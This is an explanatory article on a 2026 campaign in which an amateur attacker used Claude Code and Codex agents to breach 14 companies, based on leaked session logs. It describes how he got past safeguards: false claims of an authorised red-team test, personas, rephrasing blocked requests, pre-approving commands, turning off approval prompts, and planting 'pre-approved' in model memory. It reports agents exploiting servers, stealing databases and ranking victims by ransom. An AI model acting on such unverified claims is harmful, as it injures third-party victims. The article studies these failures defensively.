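# Why Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the amateur hacker who breached 14 companies

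## What the attacker did and how the logs came to light

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, AI models with tools that let them run commands, read and write files, and use the network to finish a task. Programmers use both for ordinary software work. In the first half of 2026, a man with little hacking skill used them to break into at least 14 companies.

The case became public on 16 June 2026 with OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. OALABS, a malware research group, had obtained the attacker's whole working folder. It still held the records of more than 1,000 sessions, a session being one continuous run of a coding agent, logged with the user's requests, the model's reasoning and the commands it ran. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safeguards against this kind of use, yet the researchers found only ten policy violations,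 the log entries that appear when a safeguard stops a request for breaking the provider's rules. Near the top of their post they ask the obvious question: "why didn't the LLM safeguards prevent this?" (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI inside both products.)

### How the logs survived

An earlier victim was a software developer who ran Claude Code on a rented server and used it for website design and other harmless projects. The attacker got into that server on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February he copied all of it, including Claude Code, to a machine he controlled. OALABS could date both events because he used Claude in the break-in and its session logs kept a record. It also appears from the logs that the developer and the attacker were both using the same installation. The theft let the attacker work under someone else's login, which matters for any safeguard that monitors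 accounts.

He seems to have done this repeatedly. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, published the day after the OALABS post, mentions other stolen Claude installations stored in archive files in his working folder.

Later, he copied the agents onto yet another machine that belonged to someone else and used it as a staging host, a server from which to attack others. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, supposes that the attacker wanted to cover his tracks. The server's owner, a friend of the OALABS researchers, noticed the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's entire working folder before cleaning the machine, and contacted OALABS in June.

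The public learned of the attacks in June, but the logged activity goes back at least to 2 February, more than four months earlier. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS describes as at least one generation behind the best models in June.

The folder was so informative because Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result in plain-text files on the machine where it runs. According to Anthropic's guide to the product, this lets users rewind a session or resume it later. The attacker had put full copies of both agents on the hijacked server, so OALABS could read his prompts, the commands that followed and the models' reasoning in between. If he had only routed traffic through the server, it would not have held these files.

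He had also revealed his identity. Help Net Security reports that he asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education history. Later he confirmed his home internet address to the agent while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines.

### How a coding agent fills in the missing skill

Many of the attacker's prompts were vague and full of typing errors. A typical one was "recon this", where "recon" is short for reconnaissance, the first look at a target. Such prompts were enough because of what a coding agent does with a request.

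An ordinary chatbot answers with text, which the user then has to act on. A coding agent combines a model, which runs on the provider's computers and picks each step, with a program on the user's machine that carries it out. Anthropic's developer documentation describes how the two work together. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to run. The program runs the command and sends back the output, which the model uses to choose its next call. This continues until the model replies with text and no tool call.

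In a harmless worked example from Anthropic, a user types a single sentence asking the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and finds that three fail. It opens the two relevant files, edits one, and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then reports that it has fixed the bug. A bigger job can chain dozens of tool calls, and the user has nothing to do while it runs unless the settings require the program to stop and ask.

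An agent can work through a break-in the same way it works through failing tests. An untrained person following a manual has to understand each step before moving on, and can get stuck on which command to run first, what its output means, which of the services it lists might have a weakness, or why a piece of attack code gives an error. In the agent's loop, the model handles all of this because every result, including error messages, goes back to it before the next step, so the attacker only had to name a target and wait.

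In its guide, under the heading "Delegate, don't dictate", Anthropic advises users to give Claude context and direction and let it choose the files and commands. The attacker did much the same. The OALABS researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, conclude that he "did not need to be an expert operator" because the agent supplied much of the structure and technical execution that he appeared to lack.

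VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* lists the attacker's share of the work as targets, goals, credentials and prompts. He also supplied a cover story, presenting nearly everything he asked for as part of an authorised security test.

### The break-ins

The attacker began work on a target by giving Claude address ranges and domain names, and Claude worked out which services on those machines could be reached from the internet. It then looked up known weaknesses in those services and wrote code to exploit any it found.

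Security researchers call such weaknesses N-days, meaning flaws that are already public, usually with a fix. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) The exploits listed in HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI's Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* are all for published flaws. So this part of the campaign needed victims who had not installed a fix and a model that could turn a public description of a flaw into working code, but the model did not have to discover new flaws.

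Once Claude had confirmed that the exploit worked, the attacker had it collect credentials from the machine, including API keys, which programs use to log in to other programs. Claude went through the victim's databases, copied entire production databases to a server the attacker controlled, and extracted invoices, financial records and personal data.

After each success, Claude drafted a file titled "PENTEST-REPORT". A penetration test is an attack that an organisation authorises on its own systems to find weaknesses, and the client gets a written report at the end. Like a real report, these files explained how Claude had got in and what data it had found. They also estimated in dollars what the data could earn, which a client would not normally want. In one session, according to OALABS, Claude ranked the victims by projected ransom value in a document called "Goldmine".

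The campaign breached at least 14 companies, but it is much less clear what the attacker gained. The agents eventually gave him a list of ways to make money from the data, including extortion and selling access to the victims' systems. Help Net Security reports, however, that nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything. He could have arranged a sale without the agents, though he would quite likely have shared a buyer's message with Claude, since he had shared his résumé with it.

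His most ambitious theft failed. By HEAL Security's account, he copied an encrypted wallet database from a server on the Lightning Network, a payment system built on top of Bitcoin. The wallet held close to 70 bitcoin, but the file was useless without its password. He therefore had Claude design a system that would spread the guessing of passwords over fourteen machines he had already broken into. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, puts the sum at stake at $4 million and reports that the attempt came to nothing. (The fourteen machines do not correspond to the 14 companies. Some of them were government servers.)

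Claude did nearly all of this. The attacker used Codex for background research, such as how criminals sell access to company networks, and to check suspicious processes and incoming connections when he worried that someone had found his own machines. HEAL Security adds that Codex tended to refuse more of the direct hacking tasks than Claude did, especially those involving live targets. This is weak evidence that Codex was the safer product, because the logs contain so little Codex activity. The attacker also had a stock of stolen Claude installations, which alone could explain why he used Claude more.

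### Why the sandbox and the approval prompts were no obstacle

A provider could stop a campaign like this one in several ways. The model can refuse a request because of its training. A classifier, a separate automatic system that reads the traffic to and from the model, can flag a request, block it or send it to a different model. The provider can monitor accounts for signs of abuse and close the ones it distrusts. It can also judge a session as a whole, since steps that look innocent one at a time may add up to an attack. When Anthropic explained incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, it listed training, classifiers and monitoring among the protections it normally gives its released models.

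Coding agents also come with controls on the user's machine. A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, and an approval prompt makes the agent ask the user before it does something risky. Unlike a refusal, neither depends on whether the user has deceived the model.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the default settings in Codex. The operating system runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, which confines them to the current project folder and blocks network access. If a command needs the network, Codex has to ask the user for approval first. Reconnaissance against another company's server needs the network, so with the default settings Codex would have stopped and asked the attacker for approval. He could approve each request or change the settings. OpenAI lets users turn off the sandbox and the approval prompts together, though it does not recommend doing so.

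Claude Code also relied on the user to approve its actions. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published in March 2026, Anthropic wrote that the product asked for approval by default before every file write and every command, and acknowledged that some developers bypassed the checks altogether. According to its security documentation, the agent has only the permissions that the user grants, and the user is responsible for reviewing commands before approving them.

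This design is sensible for the danger it addresses, in which an honest user's agent makes a mistake or follows a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a web page or file. Anthropic's explanation of Claude Code's sandbox gives the example of a hijacked agent that tries to steal the user's own login keys. The controls protect the user from the agent, but they do nothing for a third party whom the user has told the agent to attack.

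HEAL Security quotes an instruction in which the attacker authorised all commands in advance and told the agent not to ask him again. This instruction could affect only the model, which might otherwise pause to check with him. The approval prompts come from the program around the model, but he also controlled the setting that governs them.

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in that March announcement, is a partial exception. It has a second model review the agent's actions in place of the user. This model blocks, among other things, actions that go beyond what the user asked for and actions against infrastructure it does not recognise. The second rule might conceivably have caught some of the attacks, but it would not have applied here, because the attacker was using Opus 4.5, which Anthropic's documentation lists among the models that auto mode does not support. By November 2026 auto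 mode had become the default for interactive sessions, but users can still choose another mode. A safeguard that users can switch off will not stop one who means harm, so any safeguard against this campaign had to be under Anthropic's and OpenAI's control.

### What one folder of logs can establish

Almost everything known about the case comes from one research group and one folder. Help Net Security, Ahmed and Kashif all retell the OALABS post, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. OALABS does not name the companies, which is considerate but means outsiders cannot check the breaches with them. The count of 14 is based on the attacker's own tools, files and logs, some of which Claude wrote. The folder held both copied databases and agents' reports of their own success, and the reports are weaker evidence.

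The 1,000 sessions may not all have been the attacker's. OALABS gives that figure once as the total recovered and once as the number of "attacker sessions", but the stolen installation also held logs from the developer's projects, some of them months older than the break-in. If the total includes those logs, the attacker had fewer than 1,000 sessions, and the ten policy violations would be a somewhat larger share of them. The share would still be small unless most of the sessions were the developer's.

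These logs exist because the attacker left full copies of his agents on a stranger's server. A more careful criminal would not have done so, which means he may be typical only of careless attackers. Other evidence suggests that his was not an isolated case. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, of prompt histories that other hackers had accidentally exposed from machines running Claude Code, Codex and two other AI tools. It reports that those hackers also got past the models' guardrails easily. But Talos, too, was working from material that people had failed to hide. Anthropic had separately disclosed an earlier data-extortion operation, summarised by VPNCentral, in which someone used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations.

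The logs also cannot show what the attacker would have managed without the agents. Published exploits for well-known flaws are easy to find, and unskilled people broke into unpatched servers long before 2026. His prompts were vague, so Claude probably added a great deal, but nobody has a record of him working alone.

The files on the server contain what the attacker typed and the responses he received, including any message that a safeguard had stopped a request. The largest gap in this evidence about the safeguards is that it does not show what Anthropic or OpenAI could see on their own systems in those months, whether an internal alarm went off, or whether anyone looked at it.

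## Why the models accepted the claim of an authorised test

In nearly every session, the attacker falsely told the agents that he was carrying out an authorised red-team exercise, a broader form of penetration test. The first safeguard he had to get past was the models' training to refuse harmful requests, but that training allows them to help people who attack systems with permission.

### What refusal training teaches

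Developers use examples to train models to refuse harmful requests. The fullest public account of this training for a coding agent is OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), which covers the first version of Codex. (A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and safeguards.) OpenAI already had policies and training data that taught ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, and these carried over to related coding tasks. For example, a model that would not explain how to make illegal drugs would also refuse to build a website for selling them.

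OpenAI went further for malicious software. It wrote a more detailed policy, built a system that generated artificial prompts, code and computer environments involving malware, and trained the model to respond to them as the policy required. The model had to refuse some high-risk requests and answer others with only background or defensive information. It also had to help with dual-use requests, which serve defenders and attackers alike, "without excessive refusal or hedging". A model that refused every request mentioning an exploit would therefore also have violated the policy.

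In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 97% of malware requests in a large synthetic set and 98% in a "golden set" that the company's policy experts had put together. OpenAI says a later model, GPT-5-Codex, refused every request in the golden set.

Both sets of prompts were about malware, while the attacker mostly wanted help getting into servers, so these scores do not show that a criminal would get almost no help. In May 2025 Codex ran in a container without internet access, so it could not hack a live target and OpenAI had little reason to test for that. The synthetic set included some ambiguous and dual-use prompts, but a single refusal rate for the whole set does not show how the model handled them. It is also unclear whether a model should refuse a truly dual-use prompt.

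### How the attacker's own models scored

By December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, its policy covered more kinds of attack. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes training the model to be as helpful as possible on cybersecurity topics while refusing practical guidance for abuse, including credential theft and chained exploitation (combining several flaws to get further into a system). The model complied with the policy in 92.1% of cases drawn from real use and 93.9% of synthetic ones. OpenAI does not say how many of the responses that broke the policy involved a user who claimed to have permission.

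OpenAI also tried known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and the model avoided unsafe output 93.3% of the time. This test adds a trick to a request that is openly forbidden. The attacker's prompts were different because some people are allowed to make most of the requests he made.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. The company described this test as saturated, meaning too easy to reveal any more differences between models. In a second test, closer to the attacker's situation, Anthropic gave the model the standard Claude Code tools and ran 49 malicious prompts ten times each. The model refused only 77.8%.

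Anthropic then added extra standing instructions and a reminder, each time the model reads a file, to consider whether the file is malicious. The refusal rate rose to 97.35%, with 13 failures in 490 runs. Anthropic applied both protections in the released product, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to what the attacker faced.

The second half of the same test, which matters most here, consists of 61 prompts that are either dual-use or entirely harmless, and the model scores by helping. Anthropic says the topics include running network reconnaissance tools, testing websites for vulnerabilities and analysing data from a penetration test. With the added protections, Opus 4.5 helped in 96.52% of runs.

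Much of what the attacker typed would fit on that list. When Claude responded to "recon this" by scanning a server, it was doing what the test rewards. Neither half of the test measures how a model responds when someone with criminal aims sends an ordinary security request and lies about the reason, so a model could get full marks on both halves and still help that person through the early stages of a break-in.

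Better scores on the same test are therefore weak evidence of protection against this kind of misuse. Anthropic reports that the next model, Opus 4.6, refused 99.59% of the malicious prompts with the protections in place, but it was still scored on helping with the dual-use ones.

Anthropic said that Opus 4.5 could be overly cautious in highly dual-use cybersecurity exchanges, and was less worried that the model would be too trusting. In separate tests of ambiguous requests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 was more sceptical than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, and asked more questions when the user's intentions were unclear.

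The claim probably worked because the models had no way to check it. OpenAI says it wants its safeguards to preserve "authorized research and defensive operations" while limiting abuse. But authorisation depends on an agreement between two organisations, and the model usually has only the user's word that one exists. If a model makes an exception for authorised testers but cannot check who they are, anyone who claims to be one will tend to get the exception, unless something else he says or does gives him away.

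### The ten policy violations

According to HEAL Security, the attacker supported his claim of a red-team exercise by giving Claude a lasting persona as an elite penetration tester, in one version with 15 years of experience, and by insisting that the systems were a lab he owned. He often also supplied AI-written engagement documents for the supposed assignment.

OALABS counted nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex in more than 1,000 sessions. Most came late, when the hacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. Help Net Security notes that the models often correctly identified selling it as unlikely to be part of a legitimate exercise. HEAL Security adds that refusals also clustered around requests aimed at individuals and their families.

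The blocks came too late to prevent the theft, because the attacker had already broken in and copied the database by the time he wanted a price for it. Blocking that question might still make extortion a little harder for someone with no experience of it.

OALABS found that when a request was blocked, the hacker would send it again in less aggressive language, with more emphasis on the authorised exercise. This usually worked, and he eventually got his list of ways to profit. A human colleague who had just objected to a request would probably become more suspicious if the same person came back with softer wording and a stronger claim of permission.

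Opus 4.5 can do something similar, at least in tests. In one of Anthropic's simulated conversations about weapons, the model's reply pointed out "the fifth reframing" of the same question. This works only while the earlier attempts are still in the conversation. Axios reports that some of the hackers in the Talos study started a new session partway through a task to get around restrictions. The new session contains no record of the model's earlier objections.

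The published count of ten policy violations does not separate the model's own refusals from requests blocked by a classifier. It also seems to leave out some refusals. According to VPNCentral, Codex refused to scan live targets without authorisation, to navigate the dark web and to print an API key, yet the log records only one violation for it. This is probably because a model can decline in an ordinary reply, which the log would store like any other message. The models therefore resisted more often than the count implies, but not often enough to prevent the breaches.

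The number of hacking sessions is also uncertain, since some of the sessions may be the developer's and some of the attacker's own were harmless, such as the work on his résumé. If only 200 sessions involved hacking, ten violations would amount to one for every twenty sessions, five times the rate in the raw figures. But a session can contain dozens of requests, any of which a safeguard could have stopped, so the share of harmful requests that were blocked was probably well below the share of sessions with a block.

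### Who pays for the report

OALABS explains the low count with a conclusion its researchers reached some years earlier, after studying a leaked manual from Conti, a ransomware gang. They concluded that often the only difference between a red-team exercise and a ransomware attack is "who pays for the report", and they think the same holds for language models.

Individual commands can look much the same in an authorised test as in a criminal attack. A security consultant scans servers, looks up known flaws, runs exploits, searches for passwords and records the results, in much the same order as a criminal. OpenAI concedes that defensive and offensive behaviour often look very similar. Sergei, an OALABS researcher who added an editor's note to the post, doubts that even people can reliably tell them apart. In its August 2026 study of logs that hackers had left exposed, Cisco Talos found it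 difficult to determine whether some of the people had a real client or had only made up a story to persuade the model, even though its analysts had the records and as much time as they wanted.

The argument gets weaker once you look beyond the commands, because work for a paying client leaves other evidence. A real engagement has a named client with authority over the systems and a written scope that lists which machines the testers may touch. It also has start and end dates, and rules about what the testers may do, how they must handle data and whom to call if something breaks. Testers normally show that they could take a database without copying all of it.

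Talos found what appears to be a genuine authorised test. A researcher had set up an AI workspace for a private bug bounty programme on Bugcrowd, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. His instruction file named the hosts he was allowed to test and the domains he had to leave alone. It excluded certain types of flaw, limited the model to tests that did not involve logging in, and listed the rewards, from $100 for a minor finding to $1,600 for a critical one. The model had to save every finding to disk with the web requests and responses behind it. The workspace held more than 40 findings, each with its evidence and a draft report, and the model had cooperated throughout.

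The attacker in the OALABS case had some form of documentation, but his actions made no sense under any of it. He said he owned the systems, yet he copied other companies' invoices and customer records from them. His victims had no apparent connection to each other. He also used hacked machines to guess the password of the bitcoin wallet, and no client can give permission to use somebody else's computers.

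The "Goldmine" ranking is the clearest case. The attacker got it by asking Claude to estimate what ransom the stolen data might bring, and described the task as "cyber security research". A consultant has no reason to rank several clients by how much ransom each might pay, and only a criminal would commission such a ranking. A dollar figure alone would not prove much, because an honest consultant may well tell a client what a breach could cost.

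Claude could also have noticed this without remembering anything from earlier sessions. Many of the other contradictions were scattered over weeks of work, and each session on its own might have looked like a plausible test of one company. The Goldmine request showed the model several victims and the word ransom, or something close to it, at once. The models blocked other requests about making money from stolen data, so they could evidently recognise the problem, but not reliably.

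### The same claim in Mexico

Another hacker had already used a similar story on Claude, with much larger consequences. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions…* summarises an investigation by Gambit Security, which found that one person used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. He gained access to 195 million taxpayer records at the federal tax authority alone.

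On 27 December the hacker opened a session by claiming to be part of a legal bug bounty programme. He then gave the AI a 1,084-line hacking manual. Over the campaign he typed 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions on the victims' systems. Claude Code ran roughly three quarters of these remote commands. When the AI refused a request or questioned the work, he rephrased the request.

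The manual included instructions for deleting history files to hide his tracks, which contradicted the claim he had just made. Bounty hunters get paid for evidence, which is why the Bugcrowd researcher told his model to save everything. The model could have detected this contradiction, too, in a single session, before most of the damage was done.

Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) analyses logs from the attacker's own infrastructure in what appears to be the same campaign. It also describes jailbreak attempts and repeated rewriting of prompts, so Gambit is not the only source for them. This attacker seems to have been better prepared than the man in the OALABS case. He had a custom tool of more than 17,000 lines for processing stolen data, and he did more than type "recon this" and wait.

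### What Talos found in other hackers' logs

Both of those cases involved Claude, but Cisco Talos concluded that the failure of the guardrails was not specific to any model or platform. The hackers rarely needed a sophisticated trick, and usually just told the model that they were allowed to do what they were doing.

One of the most common claims was that the hacker owned the equipment. Others called their work a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition played on practice targets. A Chinese-speaking operator used the contest label while trying to view footage from live surveillance-camera services without an account, and the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. Another hacker, probably Russian, wrote in the model's persistent memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so every later session began with the claim already in place.

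The most revealing example involves bulk email rather than hacking. A man running a bulk-mail operation asked whether it was legal to send "account update" messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model answered well at first, pointing out that many of the recipients had never signed up for his service and calling the messages "phishing-adjacent". When he argued, it held to its main objection. Then he claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of a site he had run, and the model reversed itself completely, telling him that "the ethical question evaporates".

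The model even explained away the evidence against him. The datasets carried the names of other companies, which had been one reason for its suspicion. It now suggested that these were just labels his team had given the files, although he had never said so. The model had listed the warning signs but set them all aside because of one sentence it could not check.

The models sometimes refused. One would not look for weaknesses in an app on the messaging service Telegram, and the hacker had to switch to an uncensored model, which did the work without objecting. In another case, a user said he was testing his home network's defences against floods of traffic, and the model built him the tools. It objected repeatedly once it emerged that he was controlling nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then he had working software.

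Talos found that the claim often works, on many models and for many purposes, but it does not give a refusal rate, so its findings don't show how often the claim fails. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do vulnerability research or red teaming for a living.

### Whether the models should have asked for proof

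One remedy is for the model to ask for evidence of authorisation before it attacks anything, as some models in the Cisco Talos study did. When a user with no clear plan asked one to test a company's systems, it replied that testing without authorisation was illegal and asked for the web address of a bug bounty programme or a written scope. A model working with a Brazilian operator refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation.

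The models were inconsistent in accepting claims of authorisation. In other conversations with the same Brazilian operator, a short statement such as "it's my own site" was enough for the model to go ahead with password attacks. Elsewhere, a user could sometimes overcome resistance by repeating that this was bug bounty work.

Even a model that always asked for proof of authorisation would have trouble judging it. The model can read a contract but cannot phone the client or tell whether the signature is real. The attacker in the OALABS case already had AI-written engagement documents, so meeting a demand for paperwork would have taken him perhaps one more prompt.

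A public bug bounty is easier to check because an agent with internet access can open the programme's page and compare the listed hosts with the target. Such programmes are generally open to anyone who follows the rules, so a match is strong evidence of permission. This check would have exposed the Mexican attacker's story unless the agencies really had programmes covering those systems. But it cannot verify a private engagement, which the OALABS attacker claimed to have, because companies do not usually announce that they have hired someone to attack them.

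The model could instead ask for proof of control over the target, such as a code that the owner places in the website's domain records. Web services already use this method to confirm that a customer owns a site. A file on the server would be weaker proof, because an intruder can put one there. The domain check is harder to fake, but a consultant would need the client's help to pass it, and many internal systems have no public domain. Only the provider can check the identity of the person making the request, and it has to do so outside the conversation.

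Asking a user to name the client and list the permitted machines still has some value, even if he might lie, because the model can compare his later requests with his answers. The OALABS attacker could have invented a new client for each company, but his low-effort prompts suggest that he might not have kept his stories consistent. I would not put much weight on this, though, since he could have had Claude keep track of them for him.

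I think the more promising approach is for the model to refuse actions that no genuine client would authorise, whatever the user claims. One model that Talos observed came close to this when it agreed to confirm certain flaws by reading data, but declined to change or delete anything on the live system "regardless of bug bounty context". In the OALABS case, such a rule would have covered copying whole production databases to a private server, using one victim's machines against another, and ranking victims by ransom. It would not have kept the attacker out of the 14 companies, because the break-ins themselves looked like ordinary testing, but it could have left him with much less to sell.

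## What the automatic classifiers covered and which models lacked them

A provider can also enforce such a rule with a classifier that runs outside the model the user is trying to persuade and checks its traffic. By June 2026, when OALABS published its findings, Anthropic and OpenAI both had classifiers aimed at hacking, but they had introduced them with newer models than the ones this attacker used.

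### How a classifier works beside a model

The model runs on the provider's computers, so the user's request and the output of every command pass through them. A classifier there can read all of this, and the user cannot switch it off. A prompt like "Recon this" could come from anyone, but the scans and exploits that follow are much more informative.

Some classifiers read text. Anthropic also uses probes, which monitor Claude's internal activity while it generates a response (Fortune, 2026). A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in them, such as one that tends to appear when the model is writing attack code. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation.

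The classifier typically outputs a score, which the provider compares with a threshold. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the most suspicious, and that the provider blocks everything above 0.8. A request for ransomware might score 0.95 and be blocked. A consultant's scan of a client's server and a criminal's scan of a stranger's server might both score 0.4 and get through, because the two look alike. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block both scans, but no threshold would block only the criminal's.

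Above the threshold, users see different responses depending on the product. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the current rules for developers who connect their own software to its most capable security models. If an organisation's suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend the organisation's access to the model, normally for seven days, and further requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". For organisations whose data OpenAI does not retain, it also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

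Codex has different safeguards, and the early version was less strict. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when its monitors detected signs of suspicious activity, they sent the traffic to an older model with weaker hacking skills, so the user still got an answer. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice of the switch, though the request logs also showed which model had responded.

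### Which models the attacker used

OALABS, which had the session files, identifies the attacker's models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Its identification should outweigh any retelling that names a later model, such as Opus 4.6. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on security policy, also names Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), and a personal blog post, flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, names Opus 4.5. Both rely on OALABS, so they add little independent support.

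The model version matters because the safeguards changed quickly. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in mid-December, according to Uren. Opus 4.5 was still Anthropic's newest Opus model when the attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026. Opus 4.6 followed within days, and Particle News noted in its report on that release that GPT-5.3-Codex was also new. The campaign therefore began just before both companies announced stronger cyber safeguards, and the attacker could keep using the models he already had.

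OALABS accepts that the older models may have been more likely to help, but it gives more weight to the red-team story. It is impossible to tell the two explanations apart from the logs, because they do not include the same prompts sent to a newer model.

### OpenAI's monitors came one model too late

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities could be. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, a rating that requires additional protection. The company trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials, and added automatic monitors that rerouted suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected to reroute a very small portion of traffic. Users who were rerouted by mistake could report the error or apply for verified access.

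The attacker was already using GPT-5.2-Codex, the coding version of GPT-5.2, the model to which OpenAI was sending suspicious users. If he had upgraded to GPT-5.3-Codex and triggered the monitors, OpenAI would have sent him to a model similar to the one he had been using. Rerouting keeps suspicious users from using a new model's extra abilities, so it does little to stop someone who can do what he wants with the old one.

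OpenAI introduced the rerouting system with a model that the attacker did not use, so the recovered logs do not show how well it works. VPNCentral cites OpenAI's description of these monitors and concludes that the logs show why such controls need constant tuning, but the logs do not support this, at least for the rerouting system. The attacker's one recorded policy violation in Codex shows that some safeguard stopped a request, but not how well the new monitors work.

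In any case, OpenAI's gap probably made little difference to the break-ins, since Claude did nearly all of the hacking.

### What protection Opus 4.5 had

Anthropic's safeguards are harder to reconstruct than OpenAI's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, set no formal threshold for cyber abilities, so no test result automatically required a new safeguard. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic nevertheless announced "new and enhanced safeguards against cyber misuse", including probes for faster detection. It added that it "may choose to implement real-time interventions", such as blocking traffic it had identified as malicious. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) also describes real-time blocking as a possibility.

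If blocking was still only an option for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 very probably came out without a dedicated real-time block on hacking. However, Anthropic says that its Safeguards team enforces policies in real time. In mid-September 2025, two months before it released Opus 4.5, the company detected an espionage campaign that was using Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But monitoring can detect a campaign without stopping the request that starts it, and the group had succeeded in a small number of cases.

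The nine policy violations from Claude are also evidence of some protection, whether from the model's training or from a general classifier.

Anthropic may have started blocking some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.6 before releasing its successor. A thinly sourced article on gentic.news describes new cybersecurity restrictions in Claude Code, apparently from late February, and advises users blocked on Opus 4.6 to switch to Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. I would not rely on the article for the date. If its advice worked, users could get around a classifier by choosing another model from the same company.

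The first clear announcement came in April, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that "automatically detect and block" requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk cyber uses. Anthropic wanted to try the safeguards on a less capable model before a wider release of models in the class of Claude Mythos Preview, its most powerful model at the time. It had also experimented during training with ways to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking abilities.

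Anthropic may have added the blocks to older models later. A help page from around the middle of the year, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, does not rule this out, because it refers to Opus and Sonnet models without giving version numbers. But Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that until October 2026 the company's verified-access scheme covered Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Sonnet 5. If Opus 4.5 had had the same blocks, Anthropic would presumably have let verified users lift them on that model too. The attacker most likely never faced the blocks, but this is an inference from the list of models.

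### Why older models were still dangerous

This attacker needed much less than a model that can find flaws nobody else knows about. There is still a case for putting the strictest safeguards on the newest models, because a model that can find such flaws could do damage that no older model could, and every block causes some trouble for honest users.

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic describes two threats from AI-assisted hacking. One is a small state using AI to carry out attacks as sophisticated as those of the best government hackers. The other is an unsophisticated group using it to attack poorly protected targets, or a large increase in small attacks. The man in the OALABS case closely fits the second description. Anthropic also notes that a model could help people attack websites even if it succeeded only some of the time, especially novices who struggle to interpret scan results.

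His choice of flaws is further evidence of this. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues say that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are public but that some users have not yet fixed. They consider these more dangerous in some ways than unknown flaws, because attackers can use the fix to work out where the flaw is. Exploiting such flaws does not require the best available model.

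Anthropic understood this kind of attack and had publicly described it within days of the break-in on the developer's server, but its strongest safeguards arrived only with later models.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic published a detailed account of what its classifiers should block in July 2026, when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos that the company released to the public with extra safeguards. Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four categories, according to how much each helps attackers compared with defenders:

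- **Prohibited use** covers activities that are openly criminal, extremely harmful or of relatively little direct use to defenders. Examples are ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, and moving stolen data off its owner's machines. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** covers much of what a penetration tester does, including writing exploits, gaining access with them, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to another. The classifiers should block this too.
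- **Low-risk dual use** covers activities that tend towards defence, such as scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use** includes fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs and responding to a break-in. Any block here is likely to be a false positive, a legitimate request wrongly flagged as malicious.

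Anthropic's classifiers block many low-risk requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. These blocked, probably harmless requests make up the safety margin. In the made-up example above, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 would create such a margin, because a request would then have to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, which meant blocking more legitimate work.

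The rules for finding flaws are looser than those for exploiting them. Anthropic tries to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but allows it to find easier ones because defenders need to know what to fix. Anthropic does block automatic exploit generation, partly because attackers can use public reports to build exploits. Claude built exploits from such reports for this attacker.

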